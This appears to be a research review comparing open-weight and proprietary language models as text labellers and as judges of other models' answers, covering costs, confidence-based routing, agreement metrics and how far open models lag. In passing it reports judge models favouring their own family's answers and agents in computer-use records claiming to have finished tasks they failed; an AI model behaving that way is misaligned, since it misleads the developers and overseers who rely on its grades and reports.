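Three separate costs affect the gap. The developer pays once to train a model. A researcher who runs an open-weight model needs a computer with enough memory to run it, while anyone who uses a hosted model pays for each label.

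A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times the computation to train on the same text. A company that has spent heavily on a very large model has a reason to charge for access to it and publish a smaller one instead. This would explain the pattern at Google and OpenAI, but it is only a plausible motive. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish large models, so high training costs don't force a company to keep its weights secret.

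The effect of hardware on model size is easier to trace. Mehra and colleagues ran every open-weight model on one processor with 80 GB of memory and stored each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. A model with 36 billion parameters fills 72 GB and leaves 8 GB for the text and intermediate results, so their size limit is close to the largest the processor could hold. Ganesh and colleagues used a processor with 32 GB and stopped at 9 billion parameters. Hilbig compressed the models to fit on a laptop with 32 GB.

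The proprietary models in such a study have no equivalent limit, because their owners run them on whatever hardware they need. A gap measured this way shows how much accuracy a researcher loses by using only the machine at hand, not how far open-weight models in general are behind. Liu and colleagues, and Ibrahim and Zaki, did include open-weight models with more than 200 billion parameters. Hilbig also tested an open-weight model too large for the laptop, DeepSeek V4 Pro, but ran it through DeepSeek's paid service and counted it among the commercial models.

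### The price of a million labels

Hilbig's benchmark required 16,425 labels from each model. These cost about $4 with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano and would have cost about $71 with gpt-5.5 at list prices. The mean F1 of gpt-5.5 was 0.028 higher. A million labels would cost about $240 with gpt-5.4-nano and $4,300 with gpt-5.5, so each additional 0.01 of F1 would cost roughly $1,450.

OpenAI also offers a discount to customers who submit requests in bulk and wait for the results. Hilbig submitted 7,605 texts this way, and all the requests succeeded. The estimated cost was $14.13, or about $1,860 per million labels.

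Better labels were much cheaper in Ibrahim and Zaki's test four months later. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $856 per million labels and scored 8.0 points higher than Gemma 4 31B, which cost $55 on rented servers. Each extra point therefore cost about $100 per million labels, around one-fourteenth of the cost in the earlier study. The comparison is rough because the tasks and text lengths differ between the two studies, but the difference is large. The most expensive model, Claude Fable 5.1, cost $7,897 per million labels and scored below Gemini 3.8 Flash on average.

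These costs are small for most projects. Labelling 20,000 texts would cost about $17 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and $1 with Gemma. Paying people to label 300 texts for validation, at up to $1 per label, could cost more than either. Price is a serious reason to accept a less accurate model only when there are millions of texts to label. Ten million posts would cost about $8,600 with Gemini and $550 with Gemma.

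Running a model on a laptop replaces the fee with a wait. Hilbig reports these median times for 500 texts, from which the time for a million follows:

| Laptop model | Minutes for 500 texts | Days for a million texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7 | 10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 29 | 40 |

The first two models are quick for their size because they are sparse. Gemma 4 26B scored 0.9 points below the 31B model and took a quarter of the time, so it is usually the better choice for a large collection. Putting ten texts in each prompt cut the times further, to about 6 days for the 26B model and 29 days for the 31B model, but this batching led to many unusable answers on some tasks.

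Running Gemma 4 31B on the laptop for 40 days costs only about $12 in electricity, assuming the laptop draws 60 watts and power costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. But it took about 3.5 seconds per text, compared with 0.9 to 1.7 seconds for commercial services, and a researcher can send a service many requests at once. Someone with a million public tweets and $55 would therefore do better to rent a server for Gemma than to occupy a laptop for six weeks. If the texts are confidential, the laptop may be the only option.

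### Sending only the hard texts to a stronger model

A researcher doesn't have to pay the higher price for every text. In routing, a cheap model labels everything and states how confident it is in each label. The researcher keeps the labels above a chosen level of confidence and sends the other texts to a stronger model. The average cost of a label is then

price of the cheap model + (share of texts sent on × price of the stronger model)

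Ibrahim and Zaki tested this with Jev, a proprietary decision model from TypeSafe that gives a probability for every allowed label and costs $27 per million texts. Jev is not a good replacement for the best language models. It scored below the best language model on 14 of the 15 tasks in the main results, with a median deficit of 11.6 points.

Jev worked much better as a first step. The researchers kept its label when its confidence was at least 0.8 and otherwise used Gemini 3.8 Flash. Median accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, at 56% of the cost (about $480 instead of $856 for a million labels). The formula implies that roughly half the texts went to Gemini.

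When Jev was paired with a weaker language model, the combination beat both models. Gemma 4 31B had a median accuracy of 62.6% alone, and the combination reached 63.8% when Gemma labelled only the texts on which Jev's confidence was below 0.5 and Jev labelled the rest. Pairing Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with Jev raised accuracy from 62.2% to 63.9%, at 27% of Haiku's usual cost. The combination can beat both models because they make different mistakes. On 266 examples of Indian English, only Jev was right on 106, and only the best language model was right on 40.

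Routing depends on how well the cheap model's confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy. The median error was 0.157 for Jev and 0.285 for Gemma 4 31B, which was badly overconfident. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest, at 0.066, but it is far too expensive to use as a first step.

A small correction makes Gemma's confidence about as trustworthy as Jev's. Ibrahim and Zaki converted each stated confidence into log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and divided it by a constant fitted on three labelled tasks, which was 6.3 for Gemma. This lowers a stated confidence of 95% (log-odds of 2.94) to 61% (log-odds of 0.47). On the other 15 tasks, the correction reduced the median error to 0.106 for Gemma and 0.121 for Jev. An open-weight model could therefore plausibly do the first step on the researcher's own machine. The correction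 doesn't change which texts the model is least sure about, so it only helps the researcher decide where to set the threshold.

The method can fail badly on a particular task. When Jev rated the empathy of replies in online peer support, its confidence was at least 0.9 on 78% of the texts, but only 38% of those labels were right. Routing would have kept nearly all of those labels. Sending the texts to a stronger model would not have helped much either, since no language model did better than guessing on that task. People would need to label the texts, and the researcher would discover this only by checking a sample of the confident labels by hand.

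Human labels soon make up most of the budget. Suppose people, rather than a stronger model, labelled every text on which Jev's confidence was below 0.9. If they made no mistakes, median accuracy would be 94.4%. At $0.05 to $1 per human label, classifying a million texts would cost between $31,000 and $625,000.

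## Using models to grade other models' answers

Developers who compare language models have thousands of free-form answers to grade, and paying people to read them is slow and expensive. Many instead use a judge model, a language model that reads a question and an answer and returns a grade. This is text classification, with answers as the texts and grades as the labels. The grade may be pass or fail, which of two answers is better, or a score from 1 to 5.

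GPT-4 was the standard judge at first. When the prompt includes the correct answer, open-weight models now agree with people about as well as proprietary ones do. On hard cases without a correct answer provided, proprietary judges still seem to do better, but how much better depends heavily on the metric.

### What makes grading different

A codebook defines each label, but a judge prompt often asks only which answer is better, leaving the model to decide how much clarity, detail or caution should count. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of answers and asked which answer was better overall and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or specificity. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, although all 19 found one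 plan more specific and nearly all found the other more insightful.

Cao and colleagues then fitted new weights for the attributes to each dataset's reference labels. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0% without any change to the models. That gain is as large as the proprietary models' 5.5-point lead on Ibrahim and Zaki's labelling tasks. One judge can therefore look worse than another just because it weights the same qualities differently.

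Judges also have biases that hardly arise when a model labels tweets. They may prefer the answer that comes first in the prompt, the longer answer, or an answer from the same or a related model. Showing each pair in both orders deals with the first of these. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, describe a program that does this. The judge scores both answers from 0 to 10, and the program converts the scores into a probability that the second answer is better:

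probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (second score − first score)))

A lead of two points gives a probability of 0.65. The program then swaps the answers and asks again.

Self-preference is harder to detect, because a model's own answers may be better. One check is to have two judges grade the same work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 both graded explanations from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models. On one measure, each judge scored its own family's work 0.05 or 0.06 higher than the other judge did. On another, GPT-5.4 scored GPT's descriptions lower than Gemini did (0.48 versus 0.58), the opposite of self-preference. Lushtaku and colleagues note that open-weight judges have this bias too, but that outsiders can audit it more easily when they have the weights.

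### Why a high correlation can hide poor agreement

Researchers often validate a judge model by having it and a person score the same answers, for example from 1 to 5, and then correlating the two sets of scores.

| Answer | Person's score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 5 |
| F | 4 | 5 |

The person's and the judge's scores have a correlation of 1.0 but never match. By chance, they would agree on 2/9 of the answers, so Cohen's kappa is (0 − 2/9) / (1 − 2/9), or −0.29. If the pass mark is 4, the person passes two answers and the judge passes four.

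This error is harmless for some purposes. A judge that scores every model one point too high still ranks the models correctly, but a developer can't use its scores to determine whether a model meets a fixed standard.

Correlation can also stay high when a judge makes random errors, because they tend to cancel out in averages. Lushtaku and colleagues compared judges with votes from LMArena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B and Google's proprietary Gemini 3.1 Flash each had a kappa of only 0.17 on individual votes. Yet their rankings of 20 models correlated with the human ranking at 0.72 and 0.73, though the margins of error were very wide.

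The two judges performed equally well, and Gemma cost about half as much. However, the votes are so noisy that a better judge could hardly have scored much higher. When the researchers re-labelled 200 comparisons by hand, they reached a kappa of only 0.2. They also did not test any large proprietary models.

### From GPT-4 to trained open judges

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues showed that a strong judge such as GPT-4 could agree with people about the quality of open-ended chat as often as people agree with each other (recounted in Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*). Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard then used a GPT-4 model as their standard judge. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that OpenAI is now retiring GPT-4o, which several of these benchmarks used.

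Two projects from 2023, JudgeLM and Prometheus, fine-tuned open models to replace GPT-4 as a grader. Prometheus had 13 billion parameters and was trained on synthetic feedback. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.897 when the prompt included a custom scoring guide, according to *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025). However, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that fine-tuned judges did well on the kind of test they were trained for but could not replace GPT-4 in general.

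Later tests support Huang and colleagues. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) found that the newer, 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 graded worse than the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B on all but one of their datasets. This may be partly because Prometheus 2 was not trained to give the yes/no verdicts they asked for. On the LMArena votes, the fine-tuned Skywork-Critic-70B had a kappa of 0.08, less than half that of Gemma 4 31B. The open-weight judges that now compete with proprietary ones are mostly general-purpose models.

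Researchers have been slow to switch to open models as judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that 54.6% of 130 medical studies used only proprietary judges and 20.0% used only open ones. Of the 44 most recent studies, from January and February 2026, half used at least one open judge.

### Grading against a correct answer

Han and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 43 open and 11 proprietary judges. Each judge compared 1,994 answers with the correct ones and gave each answer no, partial or full credit. Three trained people also graded every answer this way, and their average pairwise kappa was 0.801.

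Han and colleagues first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human scores, which 36 judges reached. They then compared each judge's average kappa with the human average and expressed the difference in standard deviations (*z*). They called a judge "human-like" if *z* was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it was higher. Nine of the 36 judges scored below −1, so their agreement was weaker than their high correlation suggested.

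| Judge | Weights | Kappa with people | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | open | 0.813 | 1.45 |
| Gemma 3 27B | open | 0.812 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.5 | proprietary | 0.806 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1 | proprietary | 0.792 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | 0.786 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | open | 0.785 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | open | 0.780 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | proprietary | 0.777 | −0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | proprietary | 0.768 | −0.44 |
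| GPT-4o | proprietary | 0.728 | −1.55 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | open | 0.005 | −54.74 |

The best open judge scored 0.7 points higher than the best proprietary one, effectively a tie. Twenty-two of the 43 open judges and five of the 11 proprietary ones passed both tests. The most human-like judges included open models with 30 to 72 billion parameters, but the most human-like judges were not necessarily the best. For example, Mixtral 8x22B agreed with people more closely than Qwen3 30B-A3B did.

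Mixtral was also one of four open models that wrote the answers, and Han and colleagues did not test whether judges favoured their own answers. Such a bias is unlikely to explain Mixtral's result, because a judge that wrongly favoured its own answers would normally agree with people less.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found similarly small differences among newer models. Their ten judges included the proprietary GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and the open-weight GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. With the correct answers provided, the judges graded Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic benchmark. Across all prompts and reasoning settings, their accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%, and pairs of judges differed by 1.2 points on average.

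These accuracies are probably too high, and the differences between judges too small, because the gold label for 553 of the answers was the verdict that at least 90% of the judge configurations had given. On the other 47, which the researchers labelled by hand, the average difference between two judges was 12.7 points.

Judges with similar accuracy also made opposite mistakes. On the answers where nearly all configurations agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers, while OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra and its open-weight gpt-oss-120b erred only by rejecting right ones. Gemini's leniency may be self-preference, since another Gemini model had written the answers.

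### Small judges and stable scores

Biskupski and Kleber tested how large a model has to be to work as a judge. They gave 37 general-purpose models 534 items, most of them model outputs that might be harmful, illegal or damaging to a brand. One person had labelled every item. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.96.

Eight open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters also reached the final round. To qualify, those above 9 billion needed an average F1 above 0.90 on a smaller sample, so they were probably no more than about six points behind GPT-4o. Nearly all the models with 8 billion parameters or fewer dropped out. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini also dropped out, because a content filter blocked the harmful texts. An open-weight judge can therefore be more practical for grading safety tests, although Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused as well.

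Small models used as judges can look more reliable than they are. Tiwari had Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B score 300 short answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and compared the results with the average scores of nine people.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
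| Average overestimate, in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |

Llama's scores were more stable but agreed less with people's scores. Stability is easy to achieve, since a program that gave every answer a 50 would be perfectly stable. Noise in the human scores can't explain their low correlations with the models' scores, because the nine people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another.

The same two models did much better in Judge's Verdict, where Llama 3 8B's grades had a correlation of 0.78 with people's grades and Qwen2.5 7B's had 0.67. The tests differ in several ways, but the most likely reason is that Judge's Verdict gave the judges the correct answers. Tiwari's study shows a weakness of small judges, but it included no proprietary judge, so it doesn't measure the gap between open-weight and proprietary models.

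### Comparing judges with a fair human reference

Some studies suggest that model judges grade disputed answers better than people do. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this apparent advantage to how researchers calculate it. The paper re-examines three software engineering tests. In one, six people had rated 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, partly on how well each message explained the reason for the change.

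On the half of the messages where people disagreed most, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63 (Krippendorff's alpha), while people's agreement with one another was 0.40. The median of six ratings is less noisy than one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's lead shrank from 0.24 to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant.

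Looking only at disputed items also makes an outside judge look better than it is compared with the human raters. An item counts as disputed because these raters disagreed about it, which lowers their agreement with one another but not necessarily with an outsider. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the fairer human reference by 0.43. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place, that person also appeared to lead, by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python. Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the human reference.

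Judge's Verdict avoids the problem with medians because it compares both judges and people with individual annotators. But its "super-consistent" judges don't prove superhuman grading, because a judge that makes fewer random errors than a typical person will agree with each annotator slightly more often than the annotators agree with one another.

He and colleagues also put open-weight and proprietary judges on a common scale. For a single item, the score is

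(random distance − judge's distance) / (random distance − human distance)

Each distance is the average difference from the individual human ratings. If random scores are 2.0 points away, the judge's score is 1.2 away and people are 0.8 away from one another, the result is (2.0 − 1.2) / (2.0 − 0.8), or 0.67. A result of 0 means the judge is no better than random, and 1 means it matches a person. The overall result gives more weight to items on which people agree.

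| Judge of commit messages | Weights | Describes the change | Explains the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | proprietary | 0.791 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 | proprietary | 0.746 | 0.869 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | proprietary | 0.720 | 0.795 |
| QwQ-32B | open | 0.701 | 0.914 |
| GPT-5.5 | proprietary | 0.695 | 0.746 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | 0.685 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | open | 0.584 | 0.524 |

A proprietary model leads by 9 points on one criterion, and an open-weight model leads by 4.5 points on the other. QwQ-32B is ahead of the three 2026 proprietary models at judging explanations, and its 95% interval does not overlap with theirs. Those three may have been at a disadvantage because their prompt was the one that had worked best for GPT-4. The table includes no open-weight models from 2026.

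In the older data, open-weight models were much further behind as judges of code summaries. When judging whether a summary covered the code's content, CodeLlama 34B scored 0.06 for Java and 0.11 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo scored 0.57 and 0.66.

### Hard cases without a correct answer

JudgeBench, released in 2024, was an early attempt at a difficult test for models that grade answers. It consists of pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding in which one answer is objectively better. According to Han and colleagues, many strong judge models of the time did only slightly better than chance.

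*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a 2026 leaderboard of open-weight and proprietary judges on the same hard items. It tested 27 judges on 1,019 records of AI agents carrying out tasks on computers and phones. Each judge received the last few screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, and had to decide whether the agent had completed the task. Three people labelled every record, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements. The hard set contains 284 records, mostly ones on which the three labellers had disagreed.

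| | Claude Opus 4.8 (proprietary) | Qwen3.5 397B (open) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all records | 89.7% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy on hard records | 69.7% | 58.5% |
| Hard successes accepted | 60 of 86 | 79 of 86 |
| Hard failures caught | 138 of 198 | 87 of 198 |
| Balanced accuracy on hard records | 69.7% | 67.9% |

These are the best proprietary and open-weight judges on the hard set, excluding models that Sun and colleagues trained. The gap is 11.2 points in accuracy but only 1.8 in balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Qwen is far more lenient than Claude, which lowers its accuracy because 70% of the hard records are failures. A program that rejected everything would match Claude's accuracy. If more than about 54% of the records were successes and each judge kept its current error rates on successes and failures, Qwen would be more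 accurate than Claude. With only 86 successes in the set, the 1.8-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Leniency is still a serious fault in a judge model. Many of the hard failures end with the agent reporting that it has finished, and a developer who trained on Qwen's verdicts would reward more than half of them.

To correct this, Sun and colleagues trained an open model with 35 billion parameters on nearly 100,000 judgments. It reached 62.7% accuracy on the hard set, higher than the much larger Qwen3.5, but only 64.3% balanced accuracy. Its advantage therefore comes from grading more strictly on a set made up mainly of failures.

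The results probably also apply to text, because removing the agent's written reasoning and actions lowered the judges' accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while varying which screenshots they received changed it by less than half a point.

In narrower tests of text-only judges, open-weight models sometimes grade better than proprietary ones and sometimes worse. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), six judges graded translations of English sentences into formal logic. The open-weight Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.59 with human experts, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4.1, and the newest proprietary models did worst.

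*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports the opposite order for judging whether a text is faithful to its input data. Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with people, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 somewhat behind and DeepSeek V4 Pro well behind both. The researchers had tuned the prompt on DeepSeek, so the wording is unlikely to explain its lower agreement.

### Whether the gap is larger than in labelling

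There is no good evidence that the gap between open-weight and proprietary models is generally larger in grading than the 1.5 to 5.5 points found in labelling. The gap is close to zero when the judge has the correct answer. On the full set of computer tasks, it is 3.8 points, within the labelling range, with Kimi K2.5 as the best open-weight judge. The gap is much larger only when measured by accuracy on the hard records, and most of that gap reflects leniency.

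The gap could still be larger for long, difficult answers in which a failure looks like a success. Developers most need a reliable judge for these answers, but hardly anyone has tested current models on them using text alone.

A test to settle this would use the same models for labelling and for grading. The answers would be hard to grade, with no correct answer in the prompt, and half would be failures so that leniency would not raise a judge's score. Several people would grade each answer without seeing any model's grade, and the researchers would hold out each person in turn as the human reference. Each judge's model family would supply the same number of answers, so that self-preference could be measured.

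The researchers would also need several prompts and rating scales. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate the toxicity of sentences under twelve combinations of prompt and scale. GLM 5.3 ranked first in four combinations and ninth out of ten in two others.

If exactly one of two judges is right on 15% of the answers, measuring the gap between their accuracies to within two percentage points takes about 1,440 answers. Human grading would be the main expense. Sun and colleagues needed roughly 800 hours of human work for their 1,019 records, or about 47 minutes per record.

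## Whether the gap is closing, in months and in points

Most estimates of general ability put open-weight models three to six months behind proprietary ones, and this lag has not clearly shrunk since 2024. For text classification, one set of tasks has scores from 2023 and 2026 that can be compared. On the ten of those tasks where the 2023 scores look sound, proprietary models led by 5.4 points in 2023 and 5.8 points in 2026.

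### Months and points

The lag is how long an open-weight model takes to match a proprietary model's score. The gap in points is the difference in score between the best proprietary model and the best open-weight model on a given day. The two can change differently, as illustrated by the research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model.

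Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026, and scores 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, scores 153.5, so the lag was at least five months. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which was already on sale when Kimi K2.6 came out, scores 157.7, so the gap was about six points. On April 23, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. This widened the gap to almost eight points, although the lag had grown by only three days.

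Over longer periods, the gap in points is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed of proprietary progress. If the leading proprietary models gain two points a month, a four-month lag means a gap of eight points. If they speed up to four points a month, the same lag means a gap of 16 points. Open-weight models can therefore fall further behind in points without taking any longer to catch up.

### Looking back and looking forward

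A common way to measure lag is to set thresholds on a benchmark, for example every five points. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first proprietary model passing it and the first open-weight model passing it.

Suppose a proprietary model passes 60% in January and another passes 70% in April. An open-weight model passes 60% in June, but none has passed 70% by December. The lag is five months when measured back from the open-weight model's June result, but at least eight months and still growing when measured forward from the proprietary model's April result.

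The final length of the lag at the 70% threshold is not yet known. If analysts leave it out, a forward-looking average for recent months will include only the lags that ended quickly, and open-weight models will seem to be catching up. A backward-looking average avoids this error because it assigns each lag to the date of the open-weight release that ended it. However, it measures how long ago proprietary models reached the performance that open-weight models now match, not how long an open-weight model will take to match today's best proprietary one.

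The estimated lag also depends on the day it is measured. It grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model is released, then drops. An estimate made on release days will therefore be lower than an average over all days.

### Estimates that disagree

Epoch AI puts the average gap between open-weight and proprietary models at 3.5 months for January 2023 to October 2025, which it rounds to three, and at four months for January 1 to May 28, 2026. In points, the average gap was 7 in the first period and 8 in the second.

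This is weak evidence that the lag grew. The 90% interval for the first estimate runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the two estimates use different methods, with the first averaging over score levels and the second over days. Both also use a lenient rule that counts an open-weight model as caught up once the proprietary model is no longer significantly better. If Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the 2026 lag would be six months.

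Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's proprietary Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead at 368. Raschka also measured the lag on the day each of several models' weights became public:

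| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release, in days |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | by August 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag does not decline steadily. Ergo is a special case because it was the best American open-weight model but not the best overall. Without it, the lag ranges from 64 to 130 days, and the first and last figures differ by only a week.

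Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, disagree. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), with different benchmarks for each, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading proprietary model of the era. By their account, this delay has halved with each era. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, though open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

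Three eras provide very few data points for a trend, and the result depends heavily on the starting model. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind by Raschka's measure. Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best proprietary model of the time, which makes the lag zero. In Cloutier and colleagues' comparison, it was the first open-weight model to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had been available for over a year. These results are compatible because the three analyses compare Llama with different proprietary models or define a tie differently.

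### The forecast of parity on December 3, 2026

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) plots the lag on another Artificial Analysis measure, the Intelligence Index. The lag had been falling since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reaches zero on December 3, 2026.

Dborin did not take the forecast seriously and showed what was wrong with it. The average lag across the 18 measures Artificial Analysis publishes had barely changed, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most other measures it had grown moderately.

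Raschka found a lag of 93 days on the day the line predicted parity. This isn't a strict test of the forecast, because the two indices differ. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index between versions, and Raschka chose the Progress Index to have a common scale over time. Still, a three-month lag is hard to reconcile with parity.

Dborin's breakdown matters more for text classification than the forecast does. If the lag in coding can fall by more than a year while most other lags grow, an overall index is a poor guide to any single ability. These indices draw heavily on mathematics, coding, difficult exam questions and agentic tasks. Sorting tweets by stance is at most a small part of them.

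### Public and private benchmarks

Developers can train on a public benchmark's questions or on close imitations of them. Epoch AI warns that its estimates of the gap may therefore be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse than proprietary ones on private benchmarks, whose questions are not published. One 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks put the lag at four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. In both groups, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

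Training on test questions may not fully explain why the lag looks longer on private benchmarks. People who run these benchmarks often test open-weight models on another company's servers to avoid sending their questions to the model's developer. Models sometimes perform slightly worse on those servers than on the developer's own, which would make the lag look longer.

The distinction matters here because most of the classification benchmarks are public. If open-weight developers train more heavily on public tests, open-weight models will look closer to proprietary ones on these benchmarks than they are on a researcher's own unpublished texts. No classification study has tested this by comparing the gap on old public labels with the gap on new private ones.

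### The same 18 tasks in 2023 and 2026

Ziems, Held and colleagues created the test in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023), and Ibrahim and Zaki repeated it three years later with the same texts and gold labels. The 2023 test compared eight proprietary OpenAI models, from small versions of GPT-3 to GPT-4, with six of Google's open-weight FLAN models, which had 80 million to 20 billion parameters. Google had trained the FLAN models to follow instructions on a wide mixture of tasks.

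Unlike most early studies, Ziems and colleagues found no overall gap. When they compared the best model from each family on each task, OpenAI's models averaged 50.5 and the FLAN models 50.0, and each family led on nine tasks. They concluded that open models were as capable as OpenAI's for classification and advised researchers with suitable hardware to prefer the open ones.

At first sight, then, the gap has grown from half a point in 2023 to the 5.5 points found in 2026. But some of the scores for GPT-4 are implausibly low:

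| Task | Random guessing | GPT-3.5 (2023) | GPT-4 (2023) | Best open-weight (2023) | Best open-weight (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 33.3 | 48.0 | 76.0 | 49.1 | 74.3 |
| Humor | 49.5 | 43.3 | 61.3 | 56.9 | 63.2 |
| Ideology of short texts | 33.3 | 43.1 | 60.0 | 53.1 | 64.6 |
| Politeness | 33.3 | 51.1 | 59.7 | 57.2 | 66.7 |
| Persuasion in short texts | 14.3 | 23.3 | 56.4 | 45.7 | 60.6 |
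| Toxicity prediction | 50.0 | 31.2 | 55.4 | 48.2 | 59.8 |
| Ideology of documents | 33.3 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 42.4 | 71.3 |
| Emotion | 16.7 | 47.1 | 50.6 | 70.8 | 47.3 |
| Character tropes | about 1 | 36.9 | 44.9 | 28.6 | 23.3 |
| Indian English dialect | 3.3 | 11.7 | 23.2 | 32.9 | 54.8 |
| Power | 49.5 | 56.5 | 42.0 | 56.9 | 69.7 |
| Persuasion in conversations | 50.0 | 51.7 | 28.6 | 43.1 | 64.0 |
| Misinformation | 50.0 | 55.0 | 26.9 | 77.4 | 83.6 |
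| Semantic change | 50.0 | 44.2 | 21.2 | 56.9 | 76.8 |
| Figurative language | 25.0 | 48.6 | 17.5 | 62.3 | 88.6 |
| Discourse acts | 14.3 | 35.4 | 16.7 | 50.6 | 66.7 |
| Empathy | 33.3 | 22.6 | 6.4 | 35.9 | 30.6 |
| Implicit hate speech | 16.7 | 16.3 | 3.7 | 32.3 | 48.0 |

(Scores are macro-F1 × 100, with zero-shot prompts. The value for guessing on tropes is estimated from the number of labels.)

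GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on the first ten tasks and did much worse on the last eight. On seven of those eight, it scored below random guessing.

### Why GPT-4 scored below chance

Poor judgement alone can't easily explain these scores. A program that gives every text the same valid label has a macro-F1 of 33.3 when there are two equally common labels, 16.7 when there are three and 4.8 when there are six. GPT-4 scored below this baseline on five tasks: misinformation, semantic change and persuasion in conversations (two labels each), empathy (three) and implicit hate speech (six). A model that gave only valid labels would have to be systematically wrong to score that low.

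Failed extraction is a likely cause. Ziems and colleagues asked for a letter, such as A or B, and used simple string-matching to check the output against the allowed letters. They used a setting that favours valid letters but does not guarantee them. While developing the prompts, they also found that models hedged when uncertain and refused to engage with offensive language, which could explain the score of 3.7 on implicit hate speech.

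However, if GPT-4 was right on about 77% of the semantic change texts for which it gave a readable answer, its score of 21.2 would mean that more than four-fifths of its answers were unusable. A mix-up of the two labels would explain the score just as well, since swapping them back would raise it to roughly 79. The published scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but Ziems and colleagues released the models' outputs, so someone could settle the question by reading them.

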